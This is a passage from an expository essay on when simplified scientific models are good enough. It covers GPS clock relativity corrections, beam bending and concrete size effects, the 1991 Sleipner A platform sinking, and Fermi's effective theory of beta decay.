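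The cancellation is not perfect, because a receiver also uses the time to look up where each satellite was when it sent its signal. A satellite moves about 15 cm in 38.6 microseconds, so after a day without correction the receiver would misplace every satellite by about that much. The rate φ in Box's formula is 30 cm per nanosecond for the distance to a satellite, but only about 0.004 mm per nanosecond for the satellite's position in its orbit. To judge whether a clock error matters, we therefore need to know both its size and how it affects the calculated position.

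#### What "ignoring relativity" means

GPS World's argument holds only if all the satellite clocks are wrong by the same amount. A contributor called tvb states the same condition in *Einstein Special on PBS*, a post to a mailing list for timekeeping enthusiasts. The condition would be easy to break. If operators reset one satellite's clock every midnight and another's every noon, but didn't correct the rate at which they gain time, the two clocks would always differ by about 19 microseconds, or nearly 6 km of light travel. That difference would not cancel, and positions would again be wrong by kilometres.

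Competent operators who knew nothing about relativity would still notice that the clocks gained time and correct for it. Each satellite's broadcast message already has fields for the clock's offset and its drift, the rate at which the offset grows. *IS-GPS-200N* makes the drift field large enough to hold eight times the relativistic drift. The offset field can hold almost a millisecond, so an untuned clock would take about 25 days to fill it, and somebody would have to reset or retune the clock before then.

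GPS engineers now commonly skip the relativistic tuning on the ground, because rubidium clocks can jump to a new frequency during launch. They measure each clock's rate in orbit and put the correction in the broadcast message. Measurement can replace theory here because the relativistic drift is steady. Theory was still useful in 1977, when engineers used it to predict the drift before they had any clock of this kind in orbit to measure.

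GPS World is therefore right about the case it describes, in which all the clocks drift together. Ashby's 11 km is correct as an error in distance. Position errors of roughly that size are possible if the clocks drift by different amounts, but neither the size of the drift nor the theory behind it is enough to show that they would occur.

#### Users who need the time

The shared error does ruin GPS as a clock. A receiver used for timekeeping usually stands still at a surveyed location, so *D* is known and one satellite is enough. The receiver subtracts *D* from the pseudorange and sets its clock by the remainder. Since it cannot separate *b* from Δ, its time is wrong by the whole of Δ. GPS World takes 100 nanoseconds as the accuracy that users expect. Satellite clocks that gained 38.6 microseconds a day would exceed that in less than four minutes. This would affect power companies that synchronise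 their equipment to find faults and banks that use GPS to timestamp transactions.

Even in timekeeping, the importance of the error Δ depends on the task. National laboratories compare their atomic clocks by observing the same satellite at the same moment and subtracting their results. Both results contain the same Δ, which cancels, so the laboratories could measure the difference between their clocks very accurately even if the satellite's time were wrong.

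### The part that does not cancel

Real GPS orbits are slightly elliptical, not circular as assumed so far, and this gives each satellite its own clock error. When a satellite comes closer to the Earth, it speeds up and is deeper in the Earth's gravity, and both changes slow its clock. When it moves away, both changes reverse and its clock runs faster. The effects of speed and gravity therefore reinforce each other here, whereas they partly cancel in the steady drift.

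The size of the resulting error, in seconds, is

4.4428 × 10^−10 × e × √a × sin E.

Here *a* is half the orbit's longest diameter in metres, and *e* is the orbit's eccentricity, which is zero for a circle. *E* is an angle that runs from 0° at the satellite's closest point to the Earth to 180° at its farthest. The error therefore rises and falls once per orbit, about every 12 hours, and averages to zero. For a GPS satellite, it peaks at 23 nanoseconds if the eccentricity is 0.01. (Ashby's 2002 article gives 28, but the formula and the 1993 article both give 23.) If the eccentricity is 0.02, the peak is about 46 nanoseconds, or 14 m of light travel, which GPS World rounds to 45 nanoseconds and 15 m.

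An orbit with an eccentricity of 0.02 is nearly circular, only 0.02% longer than it is wide. But the Earth is about 530 km from the orbit's centre, so the satellite's distance from the Earth varies. The ellipse cannot be ignored, because the rate of the satellite's clock depends on that distance.

The satellites are at different points on different ellipses, so their errors differ at any moment. Subtracting one pseudorange from another leaves the difference between their errors, which carries into the calculated position. An error of at most 46 nanoseconds can therefore harm navigation more than an error of 38,600 nanoseconds that all the satellites share.

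Ashby describes a test of the prediction with TOPEX/Poseidon, a low-orbiting satellite that measured sea height. Its GPS receiver could track six satellites at once. Four were enough to find TOPEX/Poseidon's position and clock error, so the others could serve as a check. On 22 October 1995, the clock on the GPS satellite with the most elliptical orbit, which had an eccentricity of almost 1.5%, gained and lost time as relativity predicts. The clocks on the other satellites, whose orbits were rounder, also varied as predicted, but by less.

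Ashby says that a cheap receiver accurate to no better than 100 m may not need to correct for this effect, but one meant to be accurate to a few metres does. The designers could also have reduced the effect by making the orbits more circular. Ashby noted in 1993 that satellites in the Russian system GLONASS typically have eccentricities below 0.001, which keeps the effect under 2.3 nanoseconds, equivalent to a distance of 70 cm.

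GPS leaves this correction to the receiver because the computers on early satellites were too weak. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* suggests that applying it on the satellites would make more sense, but that it may be too late to change because dozens of manufacturers have built receivers around the existing rule. The arrangement makes mistakes hard to find. In 1989 and 1990, Ashby wrote to about a dozen manufacturers asking how their receivers handled relativity, and only two sent useful replies. One manufacturer had been counting a relativistic effect twice, which causes as large an error as ignoring it.

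### Where Newton is still good enough

Satellite navigation needs Einstein's relativity to correct its clocks, but for orbits it can largely use Newton's law of gravity, which gives the ellipses in the clock formula above. In the 1993 article, Ashby called the relativistic effects on the orbits "only barely significant" even for users who need to know a satellite's position to within 10 cm. If a clock runs at slightly the wrong rate, its timing error grows all day, and multiplying that error by the speed of light gives a large error in distance. Errors in the predicted orbit aren't multiplied by the speed of light, and the ground stations keep updating the predictions.

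Some relativistic effects cancel before a receiver calculates anything. The Sun's gravity alone would make the clock on a satellite in the Earth's shadow gain 12 nanoseconds an hour on the clock on a satellite between the Earth and the Sun. But the satellite in the shadow is also moving faster around the Sun, which slows its clock by almost exactly the same amount. Unlike the shared clock error, this effect cancels for people who want the time as well as for those who want their position.

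Weiss and Ashby, in *GPS Receivers and Relativity*, write that an ordinary receiver has to make only two relativistic corrections, one for the satellite's elliptical orbit and one for the signal's path. The path correction is nearly Newtonian. The Earth's rotation carries a receiver on the equator more than 30 m while the signal travels, so ignoring it would cause a large error. But in a frame of reference that doesn't rotate with the Earth, you can treat this simply as the receiver's motion. Fliegel and DiEsposti, in *GPS and Relativity*, find that the relativistic formula for the signal's travel time differs from the classical one by only 2 or 3 mm.

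According to *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks*, today's standard clock correction is valid only down to a stability of about one part in 10^15. Over a day, an error of that size adds up to the time light takes to travel about 3 cm. With more precise clocks, the effects of the Earth's bulge on the satellites, and of the tides raised by the Moon and Sun, start to matter.

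In the 1990s, Fliegel and DiEsposti examined the largely Newtonian program that the GPS control centre used to estimate the satellites' orbits and clock errors. The program ignored, for example, how a satellite's speed relative to a ground station changes as the Earth turns, which slightly changes how fast the satellite's clock appears to run. If each station had kept its own time, this omission could have caused an error of about 20 m within an hour. In practice, the error was about 2.5 mm, because the program kept re-estimating the stations' clocks from the satellites' clocks, so the discrepancy could build up only while a signal was travelling, which took about a tenth of a second.

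That protection depended on how the engineers had tuned the program. They had set it to adjust its estimates quickly, mainly so that it could follow sudden changes in the orbits. If they had set it to adjust slowly and give more weight to the stations' own clocks, the neglected effect would have built up over hours or days and could have caused errors of many metres, even with the same physics in the program.

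## Steel beams and a sunken oil platform: solids treated as continuous material

To calculate how far a steel beam will bend, engineers usually treat the steel as continuous, ignoring its atoms, crystals and tiny cracks. This works extremely well for bending. Leaving out detail is much riskier when they need to predict whether something will break, as the builders of a Norwegian gas platform found when it sank in 1991.

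### How far a beam bends

Suppose a beam of length L rests on a support at each end and carries a load P in the middle. According to beam theory, the middle sinks by

PL³/(48EI).

I depends only on the size and shape of the beam's cross-section. E is the stiffness of the material, defined as the stress on it (force per unit of area) divided by the fraction by which its length increases. The atoms affect the answer only through E. An engineer can find E without knowing anything about atoms, by pulling on a steel bar and measuring how much longer it gets. For steel, E is about 210 billion pascals.

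The formula also leaves out something much larger than an atom. It treats the beam as a row of thin slices that tilt as the beam bends but never slide past one another. Real slices do slide a little, which engineers call shear, and this lowers the middle by roughly a further

PL/(4GA).

G is the steel's stiffness in shear, about 81 billion pascals, and A is the area of the web, the upright part of an I-shaped beam.

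The IPE 200 is a standard European beam 20 cm tall, with an I of 1,943 cm⁴ and a web area of about 11.2 cm². Under a load of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small car, the formulas give these results:

| Length of beam | Sag from bending | Sag from shear | Shear compared with bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.3 mm | 0.11 mm | 3% |
| 0.5 m | 0.0064 mm | 0.014 mm | 216% |

Sag from bending grows with the cube of the length, while sag from shear grows only in proportion to it. The simple formula, which omits shear, is therefore more accurate for long beams than for short ones. For this beam, the two effects are equal at a length of about 74 cm. An engineer who can accept an omitted shear sag of 5% of the bending sag can use the formula for beams as short as 3.3 m. If the limit is 1%, the beam must be at least 7.3 m long.

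In millimetres, though, the error is smaller for the short beam. Someone who wants to know whether a floor will visibly sag can ignore shear in both cases. But if the short beam shares a load with other supports, the engineer needs its stiffness to work out how much each will carry, and the simple formula gives a stiffness about three times too high.

Hooke's law, which assumes that stretch is proportional to stress, is also safe here. The most heavily loaded steel in the 4 m beam lengthens by only about one part in 4,000. The stress there is about a fifth of what ordinary structural steel can take before it bends permanently.

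### Between the atom and the beam

A stiffness measured on a small sample applies to a whole beam only if the sample is typical. Batterman and Green's *Steel and bone* quotes the standard definition of such a sample, called a representative volume, which the engineer Rodney Hill gave in 1963. It has the same structure, on average, as the whole material, and it contains enough irregularities that its overall stiffness doesn't depend on exactly how forces act on its surface. It must also be much smaller than the beam, so that the stress hardly varies across it.

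Steel consists of small crystals called grains. In each grain the atoms form a regular lattice, but the lattices of different grains point in different directions. A single crystal of iron is about twice as stiff in some directions as in others, so a speck of steel with three or four grains could be unusually stiff or soft. In a piece with a million grains, the differences average out.

Batterman and Green cite an estimate that the grains in a steel beam are about 100,000 times smaller than the beam's length. In a 4 m beam, the grains would be about 0.04 mm across, so a cube with 4 mm sides would hold roughly a million of them and still be tiny compared with the beam. The scales in bone are much closer together, often separated by only a few powers of ten, and researchers disagree about whether some biological materials have a representative volume.

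The average stiffness of a composite can depend on how its materials are arranged as well as on their proportions. Suppose a block contains equal amounts of two materials in alternating layers, one a hundred times stiffer than the other. If you pull along the layers, the stiff ones carry nearly all the load, and the block is about half as stiff as the stiff material alone. If you pull across the layers, the soft ones do nearly all the stretching, and the block's stiffness is only about 2% of the stiff material's, about 25 times less than along the layers.

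To describe how the materials in a mixture are arranged, engineers can record how often two points a given distance apart lie in the same material. They then look for an imaginary uniform material that would bend as the real mixture does. This procedure, called homogenization, explains why equations that ignore steel's grains still give the right answer.

### Can atoms explain the beam?

The philosophers Robert Batterman and Sara Green argue that these intermediate structures mean steel cannot be modelled from the bottom up. A model of the atomic lattice contains a vast number of irrelevant facts about atoms but no grain boundaries, voids or small cracks, so scaling it up would give the wrong properties for a beam. Batterman and Green recommend starting at the intermediate scale and working towards both smaller and larger scales. They reject the view that engineers use larger-scale models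 only because they lack the data or computing power for a complete atomic one.

Batterman and Green's argument is more convincing for strength than for stiffness. Steels with very different internal structures have nearly the same stiffness, but one can be several times as strong as another. Bone, their other example, shows the same contrast. They mention a study that predicted bone's stiffness from the proportions of its smallest constituents by averaging in five steps. Predicting fractures also requires information about the bone's structure. Of two people with equally dense bone, the one whose spongy bone has a more open network of struts is more likely to break a hip.

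Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, accepts that engineers who scale up a perfect lattice will go wrong, but thinks that facts about atoms can still explain why the larger-scale models succeed. Franklin's example is the steel in railway tracks, which is much less brittle than a perfect lattice would be. Real steel contains dislocations, places where the rows of atoms are misaligned. As dislocations move through a crystal, they absorb energy from a passing train that might otherwise break the bonds between atoms. Regions of cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon, block the dislocations and can make the steel brittle.

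In the model that Franklin uses, the stress needed to move a dislocation is

2μ/(1 − ν) × exp(−2πd / (b(1 − ν))).

Here μ is the material's stiffness in shear, d is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, and b is the distance by which the rows are out of line. The constant ν describes how much a material narrows when it stretches, and is about 0.3 for steel. The ratio d/b matters most because it is in the exponent. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes a dislocation about 90 times easier to move. The ratio is high in metals, which can therefore deform without breaking, and low in ceramics, which crack before they deform. The model also explains why most other facts about the atoms make little difference.

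Franklin admits that some of the numbers in such models may come from experiments or from larger-scale models, and does not follow the explanation all the way up from a dislocation to a rail. It is therefore incomplete, but it does answer the claim that no such explanation is possible. For anyone choosing a model, the dispute matters less than it first appears, since neither side would calculate the sag of a beam atom by atom. The practical value of Franklin's kind of explanation is that it can show where a larger-scale model will fail. For example, the idea of a dislocation makes sense only if the surrounding lattice is fairly regular, so it is no use for molten steel. (Some theories state such limits themselves, but Hooke's law gives no warning that steel can break.)

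### Why large concrete beams are weaker than small ones

Leaving out detail affects predictions of strength more than predictions of stiffness. If one link in a chain of 100 is half as stiff and half as strong as the others, the chain stretches only 1% more than a perfect one under the same load, but it breaks at half the load that would break a perfect one. This is because the stretch is the sum over all the links, while the strength depends on the weakest link.

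Concrete has a further complication, because the stress at which it fails can depend on the size of the structure. The engineer Zdeněk Bažant proposed that the shear strength of similar beams, meaning the force they can carry per unit of cross-section, is proportional to

1/√(1 + D/D₀),

where D is the depth of the beam from top to bottom and D₀ is a constant that depends on the concrete and the beam's shape.

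Yu, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, a report that Bažant co-wrote, derive the law from the energy needed to lengthen a crack. A crack grows only if its growth releases enough stored energy to break the concrete ahead of it. In beams of the same shape under a stress σ, each extra millimetre of crack releases energy in proportion to σ² × (pD + qw), where p and q are constants. The width w belongs to the band of damaged concrete around the crack. It is a few times the size of the stones in the mix, however large the beam is. The energy needed to break a millimetre of concrete doesn't depend on the size of the beam either, so at failure

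σ² × (pD + qw) = constant.

Solving for σ gives Bažant's law, with D₀ = qw/p. A deeper beam releases more energy as its crack grows, so the crack can spread at a lower stress.

| Depth of beam | Strength, compared with a very small beam | Overestimate if strength is assumed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 D₀ | 99.5% | × 1.005 |
| 0.1 D₀ | 95% | × 1.05 |
| D₀ | 71% | × 1.4 |
| 10 D₀ | 30% | × 3.3 |

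Increasing the depth from 0.1 D₀ to 10 D₀ therefore cuts the strength to about a third. Engineers could miss the effect because, between the first two rows, a tenfold increase in depth lowers the strength by only 4%, which the ordinary scatter in test results would easily hide. *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Longitudinally Reinforced Beams* likewise describes strength in real tests as nearly constant in the small beams that laboratories mostly use and much lower in very deep ones.

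Yu and colleagues found that 87% of the 784 tests in a database were on beams less than 51 cm deep. Some beams in tall buildings are about 6 m deep, and a bridge girder that collapsed in Palau was 14.2 m deep. The large test beams also tended to contain proportionally less steel than the small ones, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

When a beam fails in shear, the final failure starts at the tip of a long diagonal crack, whose position relative to the rest of the beam is about the same at every size. Yu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that large beams are weaker in shear because, like longer chains, they are more likely to contain a weak spot. The beam's size instead affects what happens at the crack tip.

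*Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes a test of a concrete strip 4 m deep that spanned 19 m. Under the 2014 American building code, the strip should have held until the load reached 2,615 kilonewtons, but it failed at 685. The code's formula was essentially the one American engineers had adopted in 1963, based on specimens averaging about 34 cm deep. Before the test, academics and practising engineers submitted 66 predictions, half of which were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

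A formula in Canadian and American bridge standards did far better, predicting failure at 675 kilonewtons. It rests on a different explanation from Bažant's: deep beams have wider cracks, whose rough faces grip each other less well. Yu and colleagues had criticised a related formula because it implies that, beyond a certain depth, making a beam deeper does not increase the load it can carry. One test at 4 m cannot show which explanation is right for much deeper beams, but both sides agree that assuming a constant strength is dangerous. The American code added a size effect in 2019, which Dönmez and Bažant (2019) identify as Bažant's law. Simulations in *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members* suggest that the 2005 European code also tended to overestimate the strength of deep beams, and that the 2023 version is much better.

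### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a hollow concrete base 110 m high. The base was a cluster of 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. Where the cells met, they left small triangular gaps called tricells. These were open at the top, so they filled with water when the base was low in the sea, and the water pressed outwards on their walls.

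On 23 August 1991, the builders, Norwegian Contractors, were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. This would take it about 20 m deeper than it would ever sit in use. Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, describes a loud bang at 5:49 a.m., then water pouring into one of the shafts much faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The base sank about 18 minutes later and broke up on the way down. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

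Investigators traced the leak to the wall of a tricell. The designers had calculated the forces in the base by the finite element method, which divides a structure into blocks, finds the forces at a limited number of points and estimates the values in between. According to Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, the computer model had 23,000 blocks but gave shear forces only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed (*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). This confirms the usual figure of a 47% underestimate, although Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004) gives 43%.

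According to Wackers, the mesh became coarser as a side effect of saving weight. The designers had made the walls thinner, and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They filled in the sharp corners of the tricells, which shortened the walls but also reduced the number of blocks along each one from six to four. Some of the blocks were skewed rather than rectangular.

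NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulations, shows how such a mesh can go wrong. A tricell wall is essentially a beam with water pressing evenly along it, so by symmetry each end carries half the total force. NAFEMS's simplified wall is 5 m long, so each end carries the pressure on 2.5 m of wall. Under 65 m of water, a hand calculation puts that force at more than 160 tonnes per metre of the wall's height.

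The shear force is zero at the middle of the wall and rises steadily towards the ends. If one rectangular block covers the wall from its middle to one end, an engineer who reads the shear at the block's centre gets half the maximum. That is a good average for the block, but walls like this fail at the ends. Smaller blocks would help, because the centre of the last one would be closer to the end. With skewed blocks, even the average is wrong. NAFEMS tested a skewed mesh like the one in the Sleipner design and found an error of 48% at the block's centre and 62% compared with the shear at the end of the wall.

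A coarse mesh can still give the right answer if the engineer uses it differently. NAFEMS also added up the forces at the corners of the blocks, which have to balance the water pressure whatever the mesh, and got exactly the right shear force. As in Parker's account of adequacy, the method of use matters as well as the model. Simple beam theory was not the problem either. Although shear broke the wall, the wall was long enough for its thickness that sliding between slices would hardly have changed how far it bent.

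#### The missing steel

Correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design. Statoil's investigators also found that the designers had arranged the steel reinforcement badly and had not analysed the joints between the walls separately. Steel bars with T-shaped heads ran across the corners of the tricell, but they were only about 1 m long, and the wall cracked around their ends. Stirrups, the bars that run through a wall's thickness to resist shear, stopped just below the place where it failed. The formula for the wall's strength also overestimated how much the compression in the wall added to it. The formula came from a Norwegian code influenced by the same American rules that later failed badly for the 4 m strip.

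Collins and colleagues give the following figures for the wall, with pressure expressed as a depth of water:

| Water pressure | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure according to a computer analysis after the accident |
| About 65 m | Estimated pressure at the actual failure |
| 70 m | Pressure the wall needed to withstand safely |
| 105 m | Required strength, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
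| 120 m | Strength according to the design code |

The analysis that gave 62 m used a different kind of model from the original, although people often describe it as a more careful version. The original model treated concrete as perfectly elastic, so the walls could bend but never crack. The later one included the behaviour of cracked concrete, which researchers at the University of Toronto had studied in experiments for years. Its result is impressive because it came from the first run, but the researchers already knew that the wall had failed.

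The Toronto team then varied the reinforcement and found that either continuing the stirrups higher up the wall or making the T-headed bars about half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand roughly another 20 m of water. Either change would probably have got the base through the operation, but would not have met the required safety factor. After its own investigation, Norwegian Contractors also blamed the joints and the computer analysis. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed the causes.

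#### Was it an error at the time?

Wackers disputes the investigators' conclusion that the designers made fundamental errors. He argues that each decision looked reasonable at the time and passed the usual checks. Reviewers raised concerns about the skewed blocks, and the designers corrected some of the blocks. They left those in the tricells, which were skewed by 13° and 26°, because the software's handbook reported good results up to 45° and an earlier platform's design had used similar blocks. In Wackers's view, the mistakes became visible only after the platform had sunk.

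This explains why competent engineers trusted the result, but trusting it was still an error. They could have calculated half the force of the water on a wall without hindsight, and comparing the answer with the computer's would have exposed the problem before construction began. The designers did plan to check critical places by hand, but they relied on the software to identify them. Because it underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it did not flag the ends of those walls. The designers also trusted their calculations enough to specify outer walls 490 mm thick instead of 500 mm.

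After the accident, Statoil needed a replacement quickly, since each day of delay could cost $1 million in lost gas production. Finding and fixing all the faults in the software would have taken too long, so engineers went back to the hand calculations used for the first platforms of this type some 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results were ready, the engineers had designed the whole base and built most of it. They fitted the deck in April 1993, and the platform began producing gas that August.

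## Radioactive decay: a theory that states where it stops working

The physicist Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, a common form of radioactivity, gives probabilities greater than one at high enough energies. Such probabilities are impossible, so the theory's own equations show that it has limits, unlike those of Hooke's law. Physicists now know why the theory fails at high energies and how large its errors are at lower ones.

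### Four particles at a single point

In the simplest beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a nearly massless particle that hardly interacts with anything. Fermi's account was the first quantitative one, according to *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022), and it gave the force responsible essentially no range. All four particles meet at a single point. One measured constant, G, sets the strength of the interaction. Its value is about 1.17 × 10^−5 per GeV². (A GeV is the energy an electron gains from a billion volts. Physicists also use it as a unit of mass, and a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV.)

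In the theory that replaced Fermi's in the 1960s, a neutron decays in two steps. It becomes a proton by emitting a W boson, a particle with a mass of about 80 GeV, and the W then turns into an electron and an antineutrino. Experimenters at CERN found the W in 1983. *Ten Lectures on the ElectroWeak Interactions* (2007) credits Fermi, among others, with guessing that a heavy particle might be involved. A neutron has far less than 80 GeV available, so the W can exist only briefly, over a distance of about 2.5 × 10^−18 m. That is several hundred times smaller than a proton, and at much larger scales the two steps look like one.

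In a calculation, the W contributes the factor 1/(M² − q²), where M is its mass and q measures the energy and momentum it carries. This factor expands to

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, 1/M², which doesn't depend on q. The table shows how far the exact factor exceeds the sum of the first few terms. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, also decays through a W.

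| q | First term (Fermi) | Two terms | Three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.106 GeV, the most possible in muon decay | 2 parts in a million | 3 parts in a trillion | far less |
| 8 GeV | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 40 GeV | 33% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

For the decay of a neutron, which releases only 0.0013 GeV, Fermi's term is right to about 3 parts in 10 billion. The error allowed in the term depends on whether the task needs the term itself or a probability, because physicists square the term to get the probability. An error of 1% in the term becomes 2% in the probability, and an error of 33% becomes 77%.

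The corrections get smaller only while q is less than M. At 100 GeV, each correction is about 1.5 times as large as the previous one, so adding more makes the answer worse.

### Probabilities above one

Fermi could not have drawn up this table, because nobody knew M. But the units of G already suggested that the theory would go wrong at a collision energy of roughly 290 GeV. That is where G × E², the simplest pure number that combines G with the total collision energy E, reaches one.

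A neutrino that strikes an electron can turn it into a muon. In Fermi's theory, the electron's effective size as a target is an area of G²E²/π, which grows with energy. For particles that interact only at a point, quantum mechanics limits this area to 2π/E², which shrinks. The two are equal when

E = √(√2 × π/G) ≈ 620 GeV,

and above that energy Fermi's theory gives a probability greater than one. The W prevents this. When one passes between colliding particles, q² is negative, so the exact factor falls as the energy rises, while Fermi's stays the same.

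The warning comes late. At 620 GeV the energy is nearly eight times M, and Fermi's factor is already wrong by a third at 40 GeV. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, notes that the scale at which a theory's predictions break down need not be the scale at which new physics begins. For beta decay, the gap exists because

G = g²/(4√2 × M²),

where g is the strength with which the W interacts with other particles. Measurements at low energy reveal only the ratio of g to M. A W that was twice as heavy and interacted twice as strongly would give the same G, and so the same 620 GeV. The calculation could therefore tell physicists that something new had to appear by about 620 GeV, but not how much sooner.

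### Listing what a theory leaves out

Physicists now deliberately build theories for a limited range. An effective field theory describes particles and forces only at energies below some heavy scale M. To build one, physicists list every term that the symmetries allow, each with a coefficient that is usually unknown at first. (A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same, such as rotating the whole laboratory.) They then order the terms by powers of E/M, keep as many as the tolerance requires, and measure their coefficients. *Kaon decays and other hadronic processes in lattice QCD* (2021) describes a small ratio of this kind as a feature of every effective theory. With a tolerance of 2% in the W's factor, one term is enough at 8 GeV, but three are needed at 40 GeV.

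The complete list is infinite, as *The Quantum Gravity Scale and the Swampland* (2024) points out for Fermi's theory, and this once looked like a fatal defect. Calculations with quantum fields add up contributions from arbitrarily high energies, and the sums often come out infinite. In a renormalizable theory, a fixed number of measured constants can absorb all the infinities. Fermi's theory is not renormalizable, so it needs more measured constants as the required accuracy increases, but the number is finite for any fixed tolerance. *Field Theory and Standard Model* concludes that the theory cannot be fundamental but can still be used at energies well below the mass of the W boson.

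Ordering the terms by powers of E/M gives a reliable estimate of the error only if the list of terms is complete. Fermi's original formula treated left and right alike, as physicists then expected all laws to do. Experiments published in 1957 showed that beta decay distinguishes left from right, so theorists had to add terms that the assumed symmetry had excluded. Those terms were as large as Fermi's own and were not suppressed by any power of E/M.

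Rivat shows that the same method works outside particle physics. Newton's law of gravity becomes an effective theory if the force is multiplied by

1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …,

where r is the distance between two bodies and the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on come from experiment. General relativity identifies r₀ as the radius to which one would have to squeeze a body to make it a black hole. For the Earth, this is about 9 mm. At the distance of a GPS satellite, r₀/r is about 3 × 10^−10, which fits Ashby's judgement that relativity barely matters for the satellites' orbits.

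Newton's original equation contains no r₀, and constructing such a length from the masses and the gravitational constant also requires a speed, such as that of light. Rivat therefore separates theories whose structure indicates where they are likely to fail from those whose limits only experiments reveal. To estimate the limit of even the first kind, a physicist needs some measurements and has to assume that the coefficients are not far from one.

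### Why unknown heavy particles do little harm

In 1975, Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the decoupling theorem, which explains why physicists can often ignore what happens at high energies. Suppose a theory contains both light particles and heavy particles of mass M. At energies E far below M, the heavy particles only change the values of the constants in the theory of the light particles and add corrections that shrink as powers of E/M. Since experimenters measure the constants anyway, they don't need to know how much of each value comes from heavy particles.

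Antoniou and Thébault (2024) note in *Theories Without Models* that the theorem assumes an underlying renormalizable theory with different mass scales. What remains after removing the heavy particles must also be renormalizable, and the strengths of the interactions must not grow with the heavy mass. The top quark breaks the last condition. It gets its mass by interacting with the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark would interact more strongly, and its effect on the ratio of the masses of the W and its neutral partner, the Z, grows with the square of its mass. Physicists used this effect to estimate the top quark's mass before experimenters discovered the particle in 1995.

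An effect that shrinks as M grows can still be the entire quantity someone wants to calculate. Beta decay is such an effect under the theorem, and we notice it because nothing else makes a neutron decay. If the W were twice as heavy and g stayed the same, G would be four times smaller and neutrons would decay 16 times more slowly, so a free neutron would last about four hours on average instead of 15 minutes. With an infinitely heavy W, it would never decay. The power of E/M gives the size of a term, but whether the term matters depends on what else contributes to the answer.

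### The Higgs mass and the energy of empty space

Some constants, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, seem to depend too much on heavy particles. A heavy particle that interacts with the Higgs shifts the square of the Higgs mass by an amount that grows with the square of the particle's own mass. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong near 10^19 GeV. If there are such particles near that energy, the contributions have to cancel to about 30 decimal places to give the measured Higgs mass of 125 GeV.

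The cosmological constant, which acts as the energy density of empty space, is a more extreme case. Contributions to it grow with the fourth power of the energy scale. Even an estimate that includes only contributions up to 100 GeV, a range accelerators have already explored, exceeds the observed value by a factor of more than 10^50.

Many physicists take these cancellations as evidence that current theories are missing something. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) argues that at least one set of such arguments depends on which parts of the mathematics represent real features of the world and which are conventions. If the huge numbers that cancel come only from the method of calculation, their cancellation needs no physical explanation.

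Neither puzzle makes the theories less accurate. An experimenter can measure the Higgs mass and use it to predict the results of collisions without knowing why it has that value. Decoupling lets physicists make reliable predictions from measured constants, but it doesn't explain the constants' values.

The method itself fails when E is close to M, because every term then matters about equally. It also needs a separation between scales, which turbulence lacks because it has eddies of every size.

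### Is Fermi's theory true at low energies?

Fermi's theory describes four particles meeting at a point, which they do not really do, so its accuracy doesn't settle whether it is true within its range of energies. The question also matters for newer theories. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) considers the possibility that physics is a sequence of theories, each accurate only in its own range of energies, with no single theory from which they all follow. If so, physical theories might only ever be true within a range.

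In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Williams (2017) argues that philosophers should ask what the world is approximately like, given that a theory is approximately true. They commonly ask instead what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect and at every scale. Answering that question requires a theory whose mathematics is rigorous at all scales. The only quantum field theories with interactions that meet this requirement describe worlds with two or three spacetime dimensions, instead of our four.

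Williams decides which parts of a theory to believe by looking for what stays the same under several independent methods. For example, physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid so that a computer can handle the equations. On a four-dimensional grid, the simplest equations for one electron-like particle describe 16 particles. Williams concludes that the 15 extra particles are artifacts, because they depend on the spacing of the grid and how the physicist sets it up, while the behaviour of the intended particle does not.

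The same test can justify believing in composite objects as well as their smallest parts. Quarks, the constituents of protons, cannot be pulled more than about 10^−15 m apart. Over longer distances, experimenters handle protons and other composite particles, and use these particles to explain what they observe. Williams therefore counts the composites as real, as well as the quarks.

The antineutrino in Fermi's theory does well by this standard. Nobody had detected one in 1934, but experimenters did in 1956, and the theory of the W kept it. The meeting point does badly, since it appears only when a theory leaves out q², as Fermi's does.

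Rivat agrees that belief should stop where a theory becomes unreliable, but finds that this leaves surprisingly little to believe in. A quantum field is supposed to have properties at every point of space, but an effective theory is unreliable below some distance. Rivat argues that the continuous field is not even approximately right, because it includes infinite detail at scales where the theory fails. A field defined only on a grid of points has finite detail, but many grids give the same predictions, and the theory provides no reason to prefer one of them.

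Rivat's suggested solution is to call statements about fields true or false only relative to a range of scales, much as one might state the length of a coast together with the length of the ruler used to measure it. "The four particles meet at a point" would be true relative to distances much longer than 2.5 × 10^−18 m and false relative to shorter ones. This makes the claim precise but weaker. Relative to long distances, it means little more than that the separation is too small to matter, which someone who doubts that theories describe unseen things could also accept.

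#### The critics

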